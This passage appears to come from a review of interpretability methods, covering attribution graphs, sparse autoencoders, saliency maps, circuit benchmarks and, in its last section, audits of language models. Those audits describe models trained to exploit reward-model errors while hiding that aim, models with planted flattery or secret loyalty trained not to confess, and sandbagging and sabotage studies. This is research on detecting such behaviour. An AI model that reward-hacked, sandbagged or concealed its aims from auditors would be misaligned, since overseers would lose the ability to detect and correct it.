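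Some graphs miss the main step because the method takes attention as given. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt", an induction head continues with "Sally" because that word followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph for this prompt shows only that the model says "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. Similarly, when Haiku picked 1945 from three options for the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer "B" back to the letter B in the list but left out how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as essentially useless in many such cases.

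The graph also omits inactive features, though their inactivity can matter. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To find the suppressed features, the researchers had to first suspect this mechanism, then compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin.

### Pruning, grouping and naming

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers completeness by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, the default pruning setting kept 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70. A looser setting kept 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87, and a stricter one kept 27 with a completeness of 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues chose the default by hand to keep the graphs readable.

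They then group similar features into *supernodes*, also by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried covered all the groupings they needed. The published diagrams show only the supernodes they consider most important. They deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour a diagram explains, since it leaves out necessary but uninteresting parts. They leave readers to judge whether the groupings make sense.

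Grouping is necessary because the features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders made the features even narrower.

The researchers name a feature by looking at texts that activate it, the words it promotes and the features connected to it. They found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but people also made mistakes. In arithmetic, they could check their labels by plotting a feature's activation on every sum of two numbers below 100. One feature they had labelled as representing sums ending in 5 turned out to respond to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be worse for topics such as refusals, where no such plot exists.

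### Intervening in the original model

Every step so far, except measuring the errors, concerns the replacement model. To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppress or inject features in Haiku itself. They fixed their labels and groups before measuring the results, so they couldn't adjust a label to fit them.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made Haiku name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital led to answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and injected the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

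The Sacramento result is the best reply to the objection that attribution graphs describe only the replacement model. The original model gave that answer, and there would have been no reason to expect it if the graph's "Texas" step were false. For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence.

Effects on other features are weaker evidence. The researchers fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and let the rest of the model respond, keeping the attention patterns frozen. An arrow that directly connects two features within the fixed layers is bound to pass this test, because the intervention repeats the calculation that produced the arrow. Only indirect effects can contradict the graph. Suppressing "Dallas" therefore tests whether "Austin" weakens, but it is a much weaker test of whether "Texas" does.

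The researchers also usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to set features to a negative multiple of their usual value, because setting them to zero had too little effect.

Neither paper gives the share of such experiments that succeeded. But Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, though some of that agreement is probably built in, since they fixed the outputs over a few layers here too. They then made the same change in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). Over more layers, the directions became less similar and the sizes of the effects differed greatly, so the graphs are a better guide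 to single steps than to long chains.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their case studies as successes from a biased sample. For example, they saw Haiku pick a rhyming word before writing the line in only about half of the poems they examined. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method.

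### The same output by another route

A transcoder that matches a layer's outputs may not compute them the way the layer does. Olah (2025) calls this concern *mechanistic faithfulness* and illustrates it with a toy model in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. He compares it to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list through different steps.

A small calculation shows how the two can come apart. Take a network with three inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1, and two layers:

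$$h = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}(h+c-1).$$

Layer 1 checks whether $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and layer 2 combines the result with $c$. A cross-layer transcoder could imitate this with two features that both read the inputs at layer 1:

$$u = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad w = \text{ReLU}(a+b+c-2),$$

where $u$ writes to the output of layer 1 and $w$ to the output of layer 2. On all eight possible inputs, $u = h$ and $w = g$. The reconstruction error is zero, but the graph has no arrow from $u$ to $w$. On the input $(1,1,1)$, setting $h$ to zero in the original turns $g$ to zero, whereas the graph implies that nothing would happen to it. Applied to the Dallas prompt, a replacement like this would show a direct lookup from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", although the model goes through Texas.

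In that example, the penalty on active features is the same for the faithful and the unfaithful version, but in others it is lower for the unfaithful one, so training favours that version. Suppose layer 2 only repeats the signal, so $g = \text{ReLU}(h)$. A faithful transcoder needs one feature per layer, but a single feature that writes to both layers can produce the same outputs. Leaving out constants, Ameisen and colleagues penalise each feature by $\tanh(\text{size of what it writes})$. When the signal is 1, the penalty is $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$ for the two features and $\tanh(\sqrt2) \approx 0.89$ for the single feature.

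Ameisen and colleagues count this merging as an advantage because it removes repeated steps and shortens graphs. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks about Copenhagen, transcoders that write only to their own layer produced a path of seven successive "Copenhagen" features. Cross-layer transcoders reduced them all to features in the first layer. But in the longer graph, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features also reinforced each other from layer to layer. If this reinforcement happens in the original model, the shorter graph hides it.

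*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports the same problem in a toy model with a known circuit. The transcoders could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits that matched the model's behaviour. If the same holds in large models, this bias is more likely to remove steps than to invent them. It would then cast little doubt on the "Texas" step, which appeared in the graph despite the bias. But a graph without intermediate steps would be weak evidence that the model takes none.

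A related problem can arise without a transcoder, even in readable networks. The post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results on transformers trained with mostly zero weights and presents evidence that the small circuits pruned from them don't match what the full models compute.

### What a label score measures

Millions of features are too many for people to label, so researchers have language models do it and then score the labels. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate it and writes a short description. A separate copy of the model then reads the description and 100 new texts, half of which activate the feature, and guesses which ones do. The score is the share of correct guesses, so random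 guessing would score 0.5.

The other 50 texts are random, so a label that is too broad can still score well. Suppose someone labelled the feature for 6 plus 9 "arithmetic". All 50 activating texts contain arithmetic, and if only one of the random texts does, the label scores 0.99. It would score just as well for a feature that responds to 7 plus 8.

Even a precise label says only when a feature is active. If $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $d_j$ is its direction, the feature adds

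$$z_j\, d_j$$

to the reconstructed activations. The score tests the label against $z_j$, while any effect on later layers depends on $d_j$ and on whether those layers read that direction. A feature can therefore be active on exactly the texts its label describes and have no influence on the output. To find out whether it does, someone has to change it and observe the model.

A feature can also look coherent on its strongest examples but stop activating when the text is paraphrased. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked which features of a GPT-2 autoencoder stayed active. Their autoencoders keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features at each position. When they enlarged the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features and raised $k$ along with it, the chance that a rare feature survived a paraphrase fell from 0.650 to 0.585. For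 common features it fell only from 0.998 to 0.956. A separate experiment that varied the two settings independently showed that raising $k$ caused most of the decline. Many rare features score only just high enough to be kept, so a small change in wording lets other features outscore them. Some rare features may track wording rather than meaning, and those should stop activating when the wording changes.

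### Comparisons with random features

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) reports that autoencoders find interpretable features even in untrained transformers. This is in effect Adebayo's randomization test applied to autoencoders. One likely reason, as with the probes on random BERT, is that each word still has its own vector, so a feature that is active on one word can have an accurate label even though the network has learned nothing. An interpretable feature may therefore reflect the input text rather than anything the network does with it.

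Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. One fixed the feature directions at random values, and another fixed at random which texts would activate each feature, except for a trainable threshold. The third let the directions change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. They trained all of the autoencoders on Google's Gemma-2-2B and also ran checks on Llama 3.

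In one common autoencoder design, the least restricted version, which allowed features limited movement, averaged 0.88 when judged by its labels, against 0.90 for fully trained features. Autoencoders with random directions also did as well as trained ones (0.70 each) in a test of whether a single feature can reveal properties such as a text's sentiment. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance.

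They also included an intervention test. The researcher takes the feature values for "Tokyo" and inserts some of them where the model processes "Paris". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success on both.

| Autoencoder | Variance in activations explained | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
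| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Activation patterns fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders. That holds mainly for the version whose directions could move, which isn't very random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37°, so one that began unrelated to a real feature can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it. With fully random directions or activation patterns, both scores in the table drop clearly, and with random activation patterns only about 30% of the features got a label score above 0.7. Defenders can therefore reply that a strict enough baseline separates better features from worse ones. Still, a fact-editing score of 0.6 is high for features that are partly random, and someone who saw it without the baseline might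 take it as evidence of real structure.

The baselines also help explain why good reconstruction is such weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth recovered nearly all of them and the other three almost none.

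They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on autoencoders themselves. They didn't test transcoders, so the figures don't directly apply to Anthropic's graphs.

### How hard to push

Researchers also have to decide how strongly to intervene. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues found that reversing the sign of a feature group for "say a word with A in second place" barely changed the output, but pushing the group to −5 times its normal value did change it. They call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc. Someone comparing two groups could therefore mistake a difference in intervention strength for a difference in importance.

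Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, show that the choice can change conclusions. They patched features that affect whether Llama or Gemma continues a sentence with "is" or "are". If $z$ holds the activations of a fixed group of features and the columns of $D$ are their directions, the patch adds

$$v = D\,(z_{\text{source}} - z_{\text{base}})$$

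to the activations on the base sentence. There are several ways to calculate $z$ for the same activations. The autoencoder's own encoder gives one answer, and refitting the same features to the activations gives another that reconstructs them at least as well. The two patches can differ in length as well as direction, so a fair comparison has to make them equally strong in some sense.

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on 304 new inputs for Llama. They first rescaled the refitted patch to the same total length as the encoder's patch. The encoder's patch switched the model to the source sentence's answer on 175 inputs. The refitted patch failed to do so on 11 of these, and it switched one input that the encoder's patch did not. They then rescaled the refitted patch to change the model's next-word predictions by the same overall amount as the encoder's patch, measured by KL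 divergence (a standard way to compare probability distributions). The two patches then agreed on all 304 inputs. Depending on the rescaling, one could conclude from the same data that the two ways of computing features have somewhat different effects or that they are interchangeable.

No control worked best everywhere. In a test with "himself" and "herself", matching the patches' lengths separately at each word gave the closest agreement, though on only 24 inputs. Matching the overall change in predictions uses the intervention's result to set the intervention's strength, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic tool. They also don't treat the encoder's patch as correct.

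The disagreements affected 12 of 304 inputs, so they matter most for claims about small differences. The Dallas experiment doesn't depend on a small difference. Injecting "California" features produced "Sacramento", as the graph predicted, and there is no particular reason to expect a stronger push in an irrelevant direction to produce that answer. The strength of the push can still matter, because a large enough push can take activations outside their normal range. Lindsey and colleagues had to push harder when the injected features represented a place that wasn't a US state.

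### Circuits in plain neurons

Some of these problems come from the trained dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can do without it for some tasks. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. Earlier comparisons had measured neurons at the output of each MLP layer, after the layer has compressed them into a smaller vector. Arora and colleagues measured them before the compression and got circuits about 100 times smaller.

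They chose the neurons with a gradient method that treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed, much like the arrows in an attribution graph. The test itself, however, ran on the original model. They replaced every neuron outside the circuit $C$ with its average and measured how far the model still preferred the right verb. If $m$ is that preference, the score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

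where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the neurons averaged. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also averaged the circuit's own neurons and left the rest alone, which should bring the score down to 0. About 200 neurons came close to both targets on sentences that they hadn't used to select the neurons. This was about as small as circuits built from autoencoder features, and there were no error nodes because nothing had to be reconstructed.

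They also repeated the question about cities, states and capitals on the instruction-tuned version of Llama. Small sets of neurons handled individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. This result supports the two-step account and doesn't depend on a transcoder, though it comes from a different model than Haiku.

Ameisen and colleagues had also compared features with neurons, and features did much better on their measures, including automatic label scores. The two results are compatible because one concerns how few units a circuit needs and the other how easily people or language models can describe each unit. A researcher who uses neurons doesn't have to show that a dictionary is faithful, but she still has to work out what 200 neurons do and test any names she gives them as she would test the names of features.

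## Which methods work when the answer is known

If interventions inside a network reveal things that saliency maps can't, they should do better in tests where the right answer is already known. Nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary network, so researchers have to set up cases where they do.

Researchers can plant a flaw, for example by training an image classifier to label any photo with a smiley sticker as a bullfrog, and see whether a method leads people to the sticker. They can build a network that runs a known algorithm and check whether a method picks out the right parts. Or they can take any network, hold out the results of some interventions, and score a method by how well it predicts them.

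| Test | What the researcher knows | What a method can pass without |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | Which input or behaviour is abnormal | Any account of how the network produces it |
| Built network | Which parts do the work | Being any help to someone who is debugging a network |
| Held-out interventions | What happens when someone changes a given part | A correct name for what that part represents |

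As with Casper's test of usefulness, being useful and being true of the mechanism can come apart.

### Saliency maps and planted flaws

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on pictures that always showed birds against the sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned to recognise the background and could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy. A good saliency map should therefore highlight the background.

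Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from 15 methods with two versions of the right answer. The stricter version assigned all the importance to the background, and the maps' similarity to it ranged from 0.06 to 0.70, where 1 means identical and random noise scores almost 0. The other version weighted the background by the method's own map of the same scene without the animal, and similarity rose to between 0.78 and 0.98. They conclude that the maps identify the false cue. But the second version partly compares a method with itself. Guided Backpropagation, which produces nearly the same map when the model's weights are random, scored 0.82 on it.

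In the same study, 54 people played the role of quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each classifier. With integrated gradients, the median rating was 3 both for a sound classifier and for one that relied on backgrounds. With the plain gradient, the median was 4 for the sound classifier and 2 for the faulty one, though some testers still recommended the faulty one. Testers firmly rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels, mostly because its predictions were wrong, not because of its maps. So even maps that pointed at the right thing didn't reliably lead people to the right decision.

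*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanation methods have often found cues that people already suspected but seem to struggle with unexpected ones.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested something closer to the unexpected case. They gathered 24 image classifiers with abnormal training and 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting weights. For an image, let $z$ be the abnormal network's map and $z_1, \dots, z_{12}$ the normal networks' maps. Their anomaly score is

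$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from } z \text{ to the } z_i}{\text{average distance between the } z_i}.$$

They averaged this score over 50 ordinary photographs and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than every normal network's. They tested four saliency methods and Caricatures, which generates a picture of what one layer responds to in a photograph. Caricatures uses the network's internal activations but does not change them.

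All five methods caught nearly all of the ten networks whose training differed drastically, most of which were also noticeably less accurate. The other 14 were harder to detect:

| Flaw (number of networks) | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated gradients | GradCAM | Guided GradCAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels trigger wrong answers (6) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on some training images (4) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
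| One class missing from training (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the images included some with the altered pixels, all four saliency methods separated those images from ordinary ones with scores of 94% to 100%, where guessing would give 50%. Integrated gradients had missed five of the six networks on ordinary photographs. A saliency map can thus confirm this kind of flaw, but only if someone has an image that triggers it. Caricatures detected all six networks, but was not much better than chance at picking out the triggering images in most of the layers tried.

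### Searching for a trigger nobody has seen

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier. Some were stickers, some were styles applied to the whole picture, such as a jaguar's coat, and others were everyday objects. For example, the network learned to label many photos containing a fork as "cicada". Casper's comparison of 16 saliency methods with a blank map comes from this study. Denain and Steinhardt describe the results more favourably than he does, saying that most of the methods roughly located the trigger but did worse than a simple baseline.

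Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that need no examples of the trigger. These methods generate or assemble images that push the network towards the wrong answer, in the hope that the images will resemble the trigger. The researchers divided 1,000 people into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. Each person had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

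No single method helped people succeed more than half the time on average, and none revealed the styles. The group that saw all the images did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. The most successful methods came from research on fooling networks, which doesn't need to explain how a network works.

Two of the nine methods relied on interventions inside the network. Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, one at a time, kept the ten that most increased the score of the wrong answer, and generated an image for each. People did better with images generated for the output. The researchers suggest that several neurons recognise a trigger together, and that images for single neurons add distracting detail. They also warn that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real flaws may be harder to find.

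### Finding circuits with gradients and with patches

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the same models and data. It uses four existing language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. One part of the benchmark tests how well methods find circuits.

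Each method ranks the connections in a model by importance. The researchers keep the top-ranked connections, from 0.1% of them up to all of them, and give the rest their values from a contrasting prompt. For each size $k$ they measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer the circuit $C_k$ recovers, using the same faithfulness ratio $f$ as Arora and colleagues. The distance between circuits and model is then

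$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk ,$$

which is 0 if circuits of every size behave like the whole model. The final test uses data that the methods' developers can't see.

A fifth network was trained to carry out indirect object identification with a known circuit. Here the score is the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

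| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, names (lower is better) | Qwen, names (lower is better) | Qwen, colours (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
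| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Exact patching was slightly better than the gradient methods on GPT-2 and much worse elsewhere. On the network with the known circuit, it did worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, or because it tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many change at once. The second explanation can't account for the gap by itself, because the gradient methods also score connections one at a time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that gradient methods would outperform exact patching given the same number of examples.

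Gradients can find circuits about as well as interventions can, with far less computation. Earlier work found that attribution patching, a gradient method, predicts the size of exact intervention effects poorly, but a method can get sizes wrong and still rank the important connections near the top. The similar performance of gradients and interventions undermines the idea that the two provide different kinds of evidence.

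The benchmark's gradient methods score connections inside the network rather than pixels or words, so their results do not show that heat maps work. The benchmark also relies on interventions to decide which ranking is right. Information flow routes, a method that uses neither gradients nor interventions, looks for components whose outputs resemble later components' inputs. It matched some gradient methods on the known circuit but was usually much worse on the language models.

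Mueller and colleagues also report the plain area under $f$, which rewards circuits that perform well. On GPT-2, exact patching scored 2.30, so averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits are useful for finding which parts help with the task, but they describe the model poorly because it also contains parts that hurt its performance.

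*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition later that year in which researchers improved on these results. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and which method was best depended on the measure. One team averaged three gradient methods with a fourth method that learns which connections to remove, and raised the plain area on GPT-2 to 2.43. Another discarded connections whose gradient scores were positive on some samples of a task and negative on others, and its circuits were among the closest to the models' behaviour.

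### Learned features against plain neurons

In the benchmark's other part, researchers propose a simple algorithm for a task, and methods have to find where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 might record that it carries a one. If a method has found that record, replacing it with the value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Methods are scored by interchange intervention accuracy, as a percentage.

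Mueller and colleagues compared published sparse autoencoders with plain neurons (single entries of the activation vector), training a selector to pick the relevant units in both cases. They also tried distributed alignment search, which looks for directions that fit the proposed variable, and swapping the entire vector.

| Variable (model) | Whole vector | Autoencoder features | Neurons | Distributed alignment search |
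|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, colours (Gemma) | 44 | 51 | 63 | 77 |
| Continent of a city (Llama) | 53 | 64 | 68 | 75 |
| Whether to carry a one (Llama) | 35 | 38 | 47 | 54 |
| Whether to carry a one (Gemma) | 29 | 32 | 33 | 31 |

These are averages over layers. Neurons had a higher average than autoencoder features for every variable and model where the researchers tried both, though sometimes by a single point, and features occasionally won at the best layer. If autoencoders had recovered the models' own concepts, one would expect their features to do better.

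The low scores for carrying are hard to interpret because the methods may have missed the carry variable, or the models may add without one. Held-out interventions establish the effect of a change but not which algorithm the model uses, so a failure can come from either the method or the hypothesis.

High scores can also be misleading. In the competition, one team let the search use nonlinear maps, and its average score for a city's country in Llama rose from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues warn that such maps may learn the variable themselves, the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified. A simpler nonlinear map did about as well as the most flexible one, which is mildly reassuring. Arad and colleagues still ask for further checks before treating the gains as discoveries about the models.

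### Why Google DeepMind cut back on autoencoders

Many practical tasks also start with a known concept, such as when a company wants to detect users with harmful intent. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. Researchers can also train the probe on an autoencoder's features, which are easier for people to interpret than raw activations.

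In the result Hendrycks and Hiscott cite, a simple baseline probe on plain activations beat autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which ran the comparison, had hoped that autoencoder features would help most on prompts unlike the training data, since a probe built from real concepts should be less likely to rely on incidental patterns in its examples. But probes built on those features also did worse on such prompts.

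Part of the explanation may be that an autoencoder loses information. It rewrites the activations $h$ as features $z$ with directions $D$, plus a remainder $e$:

$$h = Dz + e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w\cdot h = w\cdot Dz + w\cdot e .$$

A probe with weights $w$ on the activations uses both terms, while a probe on the features uses only the first. If harmful intent is partly represented in the remainder, the probe on the features gets a weaker signal.

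In March 2025 the team announced that it would give autoencoder research lower priority. It had invested heavily in the method and published the autoencoders that Mueller and colleagues used for Gemma. It reasoned that if autoencoders were the advance it had hoped for, they should have beaten simple methods on some practical task. Mueller and colleagues mention a similar result from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models, where autoencoders did poorly against simple baselines.

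The comparisons undermine the argument that features must be real because they are useful, but losing to a probe doesn't prove that the features are false. The experiments on BERT showed that a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so its success doesn't show how the model works. Nanda's group still valued autoencoders for suggesting unexpected explanations, and a search for hidden behaviour is a natural way to test whether they do this.

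### Auditing models for hidden behaviour

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model with a secret aim and challenged four teams to find it. During training, chatbots get scores from reward models, which imitate human judgements. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and trained the language model on fake documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. It also began exploiting the other five, which suggests that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. The researchers trained it not to admit this aim.

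Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The three teams succeeded by finding the few training documents about reward models. The fastest team used autoencoder features that were highly active on those documents. Marks and colleagues found that a search for texts with similar meanings could have found them too, though they also found other uses of autoencoders that beat such a search. Because the teams with internal access also had the data, we can't tell from the game how much internal access helps on its own.

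According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), outside auditors generally have only black-box access to a model before its release, meaning they can choose its input and read its output.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour by training on either examples of it or documents describing it, and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model with various tools and could make ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent tried each set of tools 16 times per model.

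The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone. It did best with black-box tools in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for the model under investigation, succeeding in 52% to 58% of attempts. One of these tools left out the chat format and had the model continue raw text.

Tools that use the model's internals helped less. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models trained on examples, and with the stricter training against confessing, tools that had helped on easier models often made results worse. Autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Among the interventions, adding a direction meant to make the model honest lowered overall success to 22.3%, but adding a direction derived from prompts that had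 drawn out confessions was one of the two best internal tools.

This counts against the hope that autoencoders work best when nobody knows what to look for, but it tests only one way of using them, in which the agent saw features from one layer on 50 generic prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which surfaced accurate evidence in separate tests often failed to help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used them, and sometimes it couldn't tell signal from noise or turn the evidence into a guess.

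How researchers plant a behaviour also matters. The best black-box tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that were trained on documents and given milder training against confessing, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that were trained on examples and given stricter training against confessing. It is unclear which group a model with a naturally occurring flaw would resemble. More recent auditing games also rely on planted behaviour. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained some models to hide their abilities under certain conditions, and Anthropic has trained three models to sabotage its own work.

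No study seems to have directly compared how well saliency maps and internal interventions find the same hidden flaw. None of the 13 sets of tools in *AuditBench* included input attribution. The image studies tested saliency maps on planted flaws but didn't compare them with patching or ablation, and the circuit benchmark compared gradients with patches only inside the network. Internal tools have been compared directly with black-box baselines, and in *AuditBench* the best black-box tools did better.
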